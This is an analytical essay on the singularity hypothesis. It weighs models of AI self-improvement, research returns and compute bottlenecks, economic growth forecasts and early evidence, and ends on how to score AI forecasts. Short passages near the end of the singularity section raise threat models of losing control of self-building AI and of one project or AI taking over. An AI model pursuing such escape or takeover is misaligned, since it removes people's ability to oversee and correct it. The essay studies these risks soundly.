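In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that a machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the difficulty of improving it further. If effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential. To get faster growth, Bostrom assumed that doubling the machine's intelligence halves the difficulty, so that each doubling takes half as long as the last. He based this on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and supposed that the capacity of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites an economic study which found that sustaining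 Moore's law took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad uses this rise in effort to support the general objection that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty drugs approved in the United States for every billion dollars of research, but in the 2000s they got fewer than one. Replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem, because the remaining discoveries would be just as hard to make.

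The objection is probably right about most fields, but ideas can get harder to find while progress speeds up. The standard economic model of research shows how. Apart from a constant, it is:

growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability, and L is the amount of research effort. The return to research effort, λ, is usually below 1 because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β is how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero.

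Suppose instead that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth now accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 0.2. Every doubling of A then raises the growth rate by 15%, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If the exponent is −0.2, each doubling takes about 15% more time than the last. In the table, the first doubling takes one year.

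| λ − β | Three doublings | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 years | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 0 | 3 years | 10 years | never |
| −0.2 | 3.5 years | 20.2 years | never |

The three cases are hard to tell apart in the first few years because measurement errors could easily hide the difference, so a forecaster cannot simply wait to see which one the trend follows.

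The Moore's law figures show that diminishing returns alone don't rule out runaway growth. Over 43 years, research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistor counts. If every doubling of transistor counts had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply even though ideas were getting harder to find. This didn't happen because people did the research. Thorstad's example therefore refutes Bostrom's assumption of constant effort but doesn't show that λ is below β. Thorstad offers diminishing returns only as one of several reasons for doubt.

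The assumption that L rises in proportion to A may also be wrong. Copies of one AI share its blind spots, so a thousand copies may achieve much less than a thousand different researchers. But a company that hires a thousand more people has to accept weaker candidates as it goes, while every copy is as good as the original. Some experiments also cannot begin until others have finished, which limits how much research can happen at once. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that such limits could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

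### Estimates of the return to research

The ratio λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. In the simple model, growth accelerates only if this ratio is above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which is valid if progress has been roughly steady.

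They start from an Epoch estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds a year, so efficiency triples. They assume that research effort has also tripled each year, because both staff and chips have grown at about that rate. The ratio is then exactly 1, on the borderline between acceleration and slowdown. The other efficiency estimates they collect give very different ratios. Some cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

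| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Ratio if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All of training | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All of training | 2.1 |

Studies of other kinds of software don't narrow the range much. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch, 2024) puts the ratio at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and 1.1 for programs that solve linear optimization problems. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a median of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence mixed and concludes that returns could plausibly be high enough for hyperbolic growth.

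So the historical evidence doesn't justify confidence that an explosion will or won't happen. The estimates justify roughly even odds that λ/β is above 1. But those are the odds of meeting a condition in a model where researchers are the only input to research.

### Bottlenecks and the need for experiments

Thorstad's next objection is that a single slow step can limit how fast the whole process goes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up only 90 days' worth of the work. If AI does that part ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, the project takes about 11 days. Even if AI does it instantly, the project still takes ten days, so it can become at most ten times faster.

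This objection is strong against growth that accelerates without limit, but much weaker against a large speedup that then levels off. Research at ten times the usual speed would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Researchers can also raise the limit by choosing different projects. If a project had only five days of slow work, the limit would double to twentyfold.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar effect within AI software, which they call a growth spurt. AI might quickly improve one part of the training process until another part, which it cannot improve, accounts for nearly all of the cost. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, rewriting code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

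The most disputed bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Epoch estimates that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A company with a million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips.

To include this in the standard model, let research effort be L^α × E^(1−α), where E is computing power for experiments and α is the weight of researchers' work. If E stays fixed, the exponent becomes αλ − β instead of λ − β. These are the results with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, as before:

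| Role of experiments | Exponent | Each doubling of A takes |
|---|---|---|
| Research needs no experiments | 0.2 | 13% less time |
| Researchers' work has a weight of two-thirds | −0.03 | 2% more time |
| Researchers' work has a weight of one-third | −0.27 | 20% more time |
| Experiments alone limit progress | −0.5 | 41% more time |

With a weight of one-third, growth would accelerate only if λ/β were above 3, which is higher than any estimate in the earlier table. One-third is plausible because a company that spends efficiently will spend on each input roughly in proportion to its weight, and another Epoch study found that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models.

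But better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If training a model to a given ability takes half as much computing power, researchers can run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. If the number of useful experiments rises in proportion to A, the exponent returns to 0.2 whatever the weight. The number won't rise in proportion if researchers have to test new methods on models as large as the ones they plan to release, because each experiment then uses as much computing power as before.

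Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers. They found that the two inputs could replace each other easily if experiments don't have to grow with the largest models, but hardly at all if they do. Both also worked on the 2026 economics paper, which calls these findings inconclusive. A company could learn more by giving some teams extra staff and others extra chips, then comparing their progress. Because that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the computing power, or both.

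Progress might also depend on ever-larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that better methods have helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a company that stopped adding chips would soon get nothing from further ideas. Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but suggest it arose because researchers had little reason to look for methods that work well on small models while chips were becoming more plentiful every year. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for such methods and find them.

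A successful AI company can use the revenue from better models to buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include this feedback loop in a model of the whole economy in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In their model, growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research. They point out that this low threshold depends on assuming that slow progress in the tasks only people can do never holds back the rest. They think such bottlenecks are important in reality, and that explosive growth would then require AI to take over new tasks quickly enough to offset them. They also warn that if automation only just passes the threshold, growth could take many decades to become extreme.

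### Physical limits and slow gains in capability

Thorstad also expects physical limits to slow AI progress. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser chips are hard to keep cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics sets a limit, but thinks human brains are probably nowhere near it.

These limits affect software less directly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods alone cut the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is more than nine doublings of efficiency. Nobody knows how many doublings remain. If only five do, accelerating growth with an exponent of 0.2 would complete them in 3.9 years, compared with five years at a constant rate. An "explosion" that soon hit a ceiling might therefore look much like ordinary progress. A forecast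 of superintelligence depends as much on how far away the ceiling is as on whether growth accelerates at first.

His last objection is that capability rises more slowly than its inputs. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have produced linear gains at best. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

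The problem with this argument is that whether growth is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which a 400-point advantage makes a player's expected score ten times the opponent's, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) behaves similarly. Using ten times as much computing power in training adds about 15 points, but the index alone doesn't show whether that is a small gain or an enormous one.

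The feedback between AI capability and AI research depends on how much more research an AI can do when its score rises, and relabeling the scale doesn't change that. Thorstad is right that defenders of the singularity hypothesis have to show that more intelligent AI is proportionately better at designing AI, but a record of linear benchmark gains doesn't refute that claim.

### The 2026 verdict

In a paper first published in July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any contribution AI makes to its own development and others only for full automation. They ask instead whether acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that better AI would be enough to make progress accelerate without any growth in human staff, chips or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes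 infinite in finite time.

The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the effects along it. In their simplest usable version, progress sustains its own acceleration if:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software on capability > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research is λ/β, which they put at 1. They measure capability by the ECI on an exponential scale and estimate the effect of software on capability at about 6.5. The condition is met if one extra ECI point increases research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet the condition.

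Cunningham and colleagues compare two dates to see how close Anthropic is to the threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the best Claude model of February 2025, when AI had no clearly positive effect on programmers' speed. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain would give 6% per point.

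They conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. This is compatible with METR's view that AI caused most of the recent speedup at Anthropic, because the company's staff and computing power were also growing, and an acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without that growth.

The least certain part is the effect of capability on research effort. Two of the paper's authors single out this relationship in a note published by METR, and there is almost no evidence for it, according to the paper. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. The uplift reported by Anthropic's staff doubled in the few months before October. If research effort had also doubled while the index rose by less than about 4.5 points, the condition would have been met. A rise of 4.5 points takes less than four months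 at the recent pace of 15 points a year. The staff polls are weak evidence that research effort doubled, but a 9% average does not rule out 15% at the end of the period.

The result depends just as much on the efficiency estimate. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the same 9% is enough. If research effort has grown faster than threefold a year, the threshold rises again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

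Another method in the paper makes runaway growth look less likely. It multiplies AI's share of research spending by a measure of how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older studies estimate that measure at 0.15 to 0.3. With the higher figure, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and with the lower figure even the whole budget would not be enough. No company publishes this share, but it is rising. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart showing the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI increasing from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. That would be about $150,000 over a working year, which is probably still much less than the researcher's pay.

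An experiment by METR also suggests that the feedback weakens quickly. AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found the first improvements cheaply, but once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, spending more achieved almost nothing. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The experiment tested one optimization task, and later models may keep finding improvements for longer.

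Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. AI could become extremely good at mathematics, improving algorithms and other work whose results are easy to check, while getting better at messier jobs no faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, though a narrow system might also discover methods that help with everything else. They find none of the evidence for a bottleneck overwhelming, and they write in the METR note that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

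### Is a weaker claim enough?

Thorstad's critics can defend a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, distinguish a strong version from a weak one. The strong version keeps the demanding growth assumptions that Thorstad attacks, while the weak version needs only a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version with a mathematical model and evidence on the returns to research.

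Other writers define these terms differently. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses "weak singularity" to mean only that machines become more intelligent than people, and "strong singularity" to mean that machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. A reader who sees "weak singularity" should check which meaning the writer intends.

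Thorstad's objections do much less damage to the weak version. Even if ideas get harder to find and a tenth of the work can't be sped up, AI could still make ten years' progress in one. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could bring changes that matter for safety in a short time. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) gave a probability of about 60% that an explosion driven by software would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would fit in more than ten. Their inputs included the wide range of returns above, so these estimates rest mostly on judgment rather than measurement.

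The weak version is enough to support some conclusions, such as the worry that people will have too little time to react. If AI advances ten times as fast as now, a safety study that takes a year will be as out of date when it is finished as a ten-year study would be today, unless AI speeds up safety research as well. Other worries don't depend on any claim about growth. Anthropic warns that people may be more likely to lose control of AI systems that can build their own successors, and this could be true even if each successor were only slightly better than the last.

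The weak version gives less support to the claim that one company or one AI will take over the world. In Bostrom's argument, an intelligence explosion lets a single project get so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Suppose that each company's progress speeds up tenfold for one year, and that the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival, so its fast year starts three months earlier. When the rival's fast year starts, the leader is ahead by 30 months of ordinary progress. The gap stays at 30 months until the leader's fast year ends, then shrinks back to three months over the next three months. Under the strong version, the leader could keep pulling ahead until it reached a ceiling.

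A lead of less than a year could still be long enough to do permanent harm, but that claim needs its own argument. Thorstad says that people who give up the singularity hypothesis have to show how less powerful AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, when even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably not be enough. They also have to explain why people should act now if the danger is far off. The weak version answers this second challenge only if AI will soon be able to do most AI research. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Someone could accept that forecast and still expect the successors to improve slowly.

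## Would more capable AI transform the economy quickly?

AI could take over research inside one company while the rest of the economy went on growing at 2% a year. A forecast of economic transformation therefore needs a separate premise about how AI capability turns into output. Once the AI exists, several more things have to be true:

1. Businesses adopt the AI and reorganise their work around it.
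2. It is reliable enough to work without a person checking everything.
3. Someone builds the chips, power stations, robots and factories it needs.
4. Regulators, courts, insurers and professional bodies allow it.
5. The tasks that AI still cannot do don't hold back everything else.

Slow adoption or cautious regulation mostly delays the transformation. Tasks that only people can do may also limit how large it ever gets, and they are the main reason economists' estimates differ so much.

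### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, uses a version of a result called Hulten's theorem. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, productivity rises by roughly:

share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If a tenth of all spending goes on tasks that AI makes 20% cheaper, for example, productivity rises by about 2%.

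Acemoglu took the inputs from earlier research:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect, by value | 19.9% | Ratings of what language models could do in each occupation |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs on an affected task | 27% | Two studies of workers using AI assistants |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 53.5% | Industry data |

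Multiplying the first two rows gives 4.6% of tasks, and multiplying the last two gives a cost saving of 14.4%. The product of these two results is a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade, which adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to growth each year.

The next table changes three of the inputs one at a time and then together.

| Change | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
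| None | 0.66% |
| AI can affect twice as many tasks | 1.3% |
| AI saves 99% of the labour cost | 2.4% |
| Every task AI can affect is worth automating | 2.9% |
| All three changes | 21% |

The 23% figure looks the most dated. A business that wanted computer vision often had to pay for a custom system, and a small firm might never recoup the cost. A general-purpose language model needs much less work before a firm can start using it.

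The 27% figure is also too low for some kinds of work. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that an agent could do a one-hour coding task for $0.30 when a person would charge $30, a saving of 99%. But that saving applies only to tasks the agent completes, and the average across all of a worker's tasks is much smaller. In February 2026, METR estimated that experienced programmers took only 18% less time with AI, although it thought the true reduction was probably larger. So the evidence since 2024 shows a much clearer increase in the largest savings than in the average.

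Other economists have used similar methods with different inputs. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025), which counts a wider range of occupations, projects a gain of about 1.5% by 2035.

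None of these inputs produces explosive growth. Even a 21% gain adds only about two percentage points a year for a decade, because the formula counts only a one-off saving on work that people already do. The formula is also an approximation for small changes, so it becomes unreliable if AI changes most of the economy. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones, such as faster research. The objection is fair, because 0.66% is a reasonable estimate of what the AI assistants of 2023 would save on existing tasks, but not of what much more capable AI would do.

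### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* examines what would happen if AI could do nearly everything that workers do. An economy can build more machines but cannot quickly produce more people, so each extra machine adds less once workers are fully occupied. If it could also build AI workers, that limit would disappear. Davidson describes the resulting loop, in which more output funds more AI systems, which find more ideas, which raise output again.

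Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth could pass 30% a year even if technology stood still. In their model, this happens if the cost of an AI that does one person's work, c, is low enough:

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here s is the fraction of output that the economy invests. In 2023 they put c at about $15,000, the cost of enough hardware to match one estimate of the brain's computation. An economy that invests 20% of its output, as many rich countries have done, would then just meet the condition. If the brain does ten times as much computation as that estimate, c is $150,000, and investing all output would just be enough. But the price of hardware was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate c would fall tenfold in about eight years. The estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies. It also depends on how fast equipment wears out. If chips and machines wore out at 30%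 a year, the economy would have to invest about 40% of its output.

Epoch's interactive model, *GATE* (2025), simulates a feedback loop in which investment buys chips and better algorithms, these let AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Building chip factories or other capital very quickly costs extra, which slows the loop. Users can choose how much computing power full automation needs and how much the remaining human tasks hold back production.

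GATE can show what a set of assumptions implies, but not which assumptions are right. It also does not distinguish mental from manual tasks, so it is poorly suited to a future in which AI writes excellent software but cannot do manual work such as plumbing.

### The assumption that separates the answers

Acemoglu assumes that AI makes 4.6% of tasks somewhat cheaper, while the explosive-growth models assume that it can replace people at nearly all tasks. Between those extremes, the result depends on how well the things AI makes plentiful can substitute for the things that remain scarce. For example, a hospital with free, instant diagnoses can still treat only as many patients as its nurses and beds allow.

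Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so unlimited output of some tasks cannot make up for having none of another. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) uses the example of desktop computers, which give people 100 million times as many transistors as they had in the 1970s. People are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

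Weak links do not rule out explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, AI makes the output of automated tasks practically unlimited, and all other resources move to the remaining tasks. If a fraction f of tasks remains, total output rises by a factor of 1/f². They calculate the result for 90% automation, and the other rows in the table apply their formula.

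| Tasks automated | Output multiplies by | Growth averages 30% a year if this takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 5 months |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 4 | 5.3 years |
| 90% | 100 | 17.6 years |

Early automation raises output little, and most of the gain comes when automation is nearly complete. These gains are upper limits, because AI cannot supply unlimited output without unlimited chips. If AI adds nine times as much input to each task as people supply now, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run perhaps 100 million human-level AI workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American workforce.

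Jones and Tonetti try to learn from history how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks. They estimate that machines have improved at a given task at least three percentage points a year faster than people have, so the economy gains by moving tasks from people to machines. If American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023.

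In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth in the model accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. The paper is a preliminary draft, and one of its main inputs is shaky because the researchers asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated each year, a step they call "heroic".

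Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the model leaves out what is new about AI. It has no digital workers that investment can multiply, and it spreads innovation over all tasks, even though companies would have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, partly because its author thinks automation will come sooner.

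The main question is therefore how quickly AI takes over the last, hardest tasks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple simulation in which full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. That simulation leaves out bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's projections, bottlenecks limit growth for decades because AI takes over new tasks too slowly to offset them.

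Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economic models and concluded that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not. Much of the remaining work is physical, so someone who forecasts a superhuman AI researcher and then explosive growth also has to explain who or what will build the factories.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that even very capable AI will spread slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect profound changes, but over decades.

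"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process by which AI changes the economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. In this account, each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention does little to speed up the later ones. For example, a better language model is an invention, and a legal research tool built on it is a product. Law firms still have to change how they work, and courts may have to change their rules.

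Some of those changes need many people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious to everyone. They also say that AI usually speeds up parts of a job that were not the bottleneck, because earlier software had already captured the easy gains. In law and scientific research, competitors may use the extra output against each other. For example, both sides in a lawsuit may write longer briefs, and nobody is better off.

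They think self-improving AI would still face these limits, because most of the obstacles lie outside the AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, adds that their argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down, and that readers who became more sympathetic to it after a disappointing model release had misunderstood it.

The guide also argues that ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months do not prove rapid adoption, because that figure counts people who tried a free website, and releasing a product does not mean its use has spread. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly says that figure applies to the free version and puts the share among paying customers at under 7%. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot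 for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

The ChatGPT figures are weaker evidence than they seem. According to the guide, use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. Users didn't have to learn anything, so at least one barrier to adoption was a design fault that OpenAI could fix quickly. Hospitals are a better example of slow adoption, because AI companies can't remove malpractice law or professional rules by updating their software.

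*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that even if AI transforms the economy slowly, the transformation could still be unlike any before it. This is right, but it is a point about how to classify AI and is of little help in judging speed. Coey's digital workers are a more serious challenge. A firm has to reorganise around a new tool, but it might be able to hire an AI that could do a whole job without reorganising, and a new firm staffed by such AI would have no old habits to change. Regulation and physical work would still slow the transformation.

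Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for allowing AI would be so large. They compare such regulation to Britain's attempt to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country between the 1780s and the 1840s, which smugglers defeated. The example shows that bans can be evaded, but it gives less support to forecasts of a transformation within five years, because industrial technology took decades to spread even with the smugglers' help.

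Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They also predict that the world of 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025". Readers can check this soon, but the prediction is loose, so a sceptic should ask what would have to look different for it to fail. They decline to offer detailed scenarios for later years, which makes their view harder to test than *AI 2027*.

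### What the economy shows so far

Employment data fit both views. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics covered in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain part of the decline there.

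People who expect explosive growth can read a drop in the hiring of beginners as the first sign of general automation, but those who expect slow diffusion can reply that it is much easier for a company to stop hiring beginners than to do without its experienced staff. A large fall in the employment of experienced workers while their industries produced more than ever would be hard to reconcile with slow diffusion. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whom Hinton expected AI to replace.

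The pace of discovery is a second kind of evidence. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for changes in the public record of three fields. The clearest change is in finding software security flaws.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 42% |
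| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 1.3% |

AI gets a small share of the credit for finding flaws in Firefox and Microsoft software, perhaps because many reports don't say how someone found the flaw. Real-world damage has grown more slowly than the number of disclosed flaws. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. Attacks can come months or years after a disclosure, so the gap may close.

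METR thought progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but found this hard to measure. The monthly number of combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) analysed papers posted online up to June and found no increase in the number of results per paper. By August, AI had also helped to settle three questions from five well-known lists of open problems, including the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. METR counts this as weak evidence of acceleration.

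METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven series on algorithms it examined, only two of which included contributions from AI. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. AI companies may be hiding their best improvements to AI software, which would fit METR's later finding that the pace of progress inside Anthropic had doubled, but they have little reason to hide a better chess program. Differences in spending may explain more than secrecy does, since Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of free AI use for finding and fixing security flaws.

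These discoveries are strong evidence of AI's capability but weak evidence about its effect on the economy. A proof or a security flaw is fairly easy to check, and finding one doesn't require a licence, a factory or a reorganised company. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every figure and still expect hospitals to change slowly. They would find it harder to explain faster progress in drugs or materials, where AI's ideas have to go through laboratories and regulators.

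Revenue is a better test because customers pay only for AI they expect to be useful. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. This counts against the idea that businesses are barely using AI. But small revenues can grow very fast, so the growth so far fits both views.

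If AI companies earn $100 billion a year, less than 0.1% of world output, and their revenue grows fourfold each year, it will reach $6.4 trillion after three years and $102 trillion after five, which is most of what the world produces today. Within about five years, either revenue growth must slow sharply or the world economy must become much larger.

AI's share of all spending would help to show whether weak links are limiting growth. When one task becomes very cheap and the others do not, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, as happened with many kinds of computing. As AI prices fall, AI's share can keep rising only if it takes over new tasks faster than the old ones get cheaper. A share that levelled off at 1% or 2% would favour Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, while one that passed 10% and kept climbing would favour Erdil and Besiroglu's faster one.

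## What do past forecasts teach about new ones?

Nobody will know for years whether AI will make the world economy grow at 30% a year, but readers can already check some older forecasts of AI progress, or at least parts of them.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast is easy to score if the forecaster stated it before anyone knew the outcome, worded it so that people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it came true, and gave it a probability. A common scoring rule is the Brier score:

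score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% about everything always scores 0.25.

Hit rates are hard to interpret without knowing the probability the forecaster gave each prediction. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has published grades for 69 of its own predictions: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. With a hit rate of 48%, a forecaster who gave each prediction a 50% chance would be well calibrated, but one who gave each a 90% chance would be badly overconfident.

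One hit or miss is weak evidence about a forecaster. Suppose two forecasters seem equally trustworthy, and one gives an event a 70% chance while the other gives it 40%. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is only 1.75, so a reader's confidence in the first forecaster over the second should rise from 50% to 64%. If the two disagree in the same way about ten independent events and seven of them happen, the ratio is 6.3 and that confidence should rise to 86%.

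AGI will arrive only once, so no one can build a track record of forecasting its date. But a forecast rests on several premises, which can be checked sooner. Scoring each premise separately also shows whether a forecaster who was right had good reasons, and whether one who was wrong made one mistake or many.

### The biological anchors report

The best test case is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" for Open Philanthropy. It estimates when a developer will be able to afford enough computing power to train a transformative AI model. To do this, Cotra estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020 and how quickly that amount would become affordable.

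For the first question, Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it took to produce one. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* sets out the six answers and the weight Cotra gave each:

| Anchor | Training would take about | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 operations | 5% |
| A brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
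| A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| A brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| A brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

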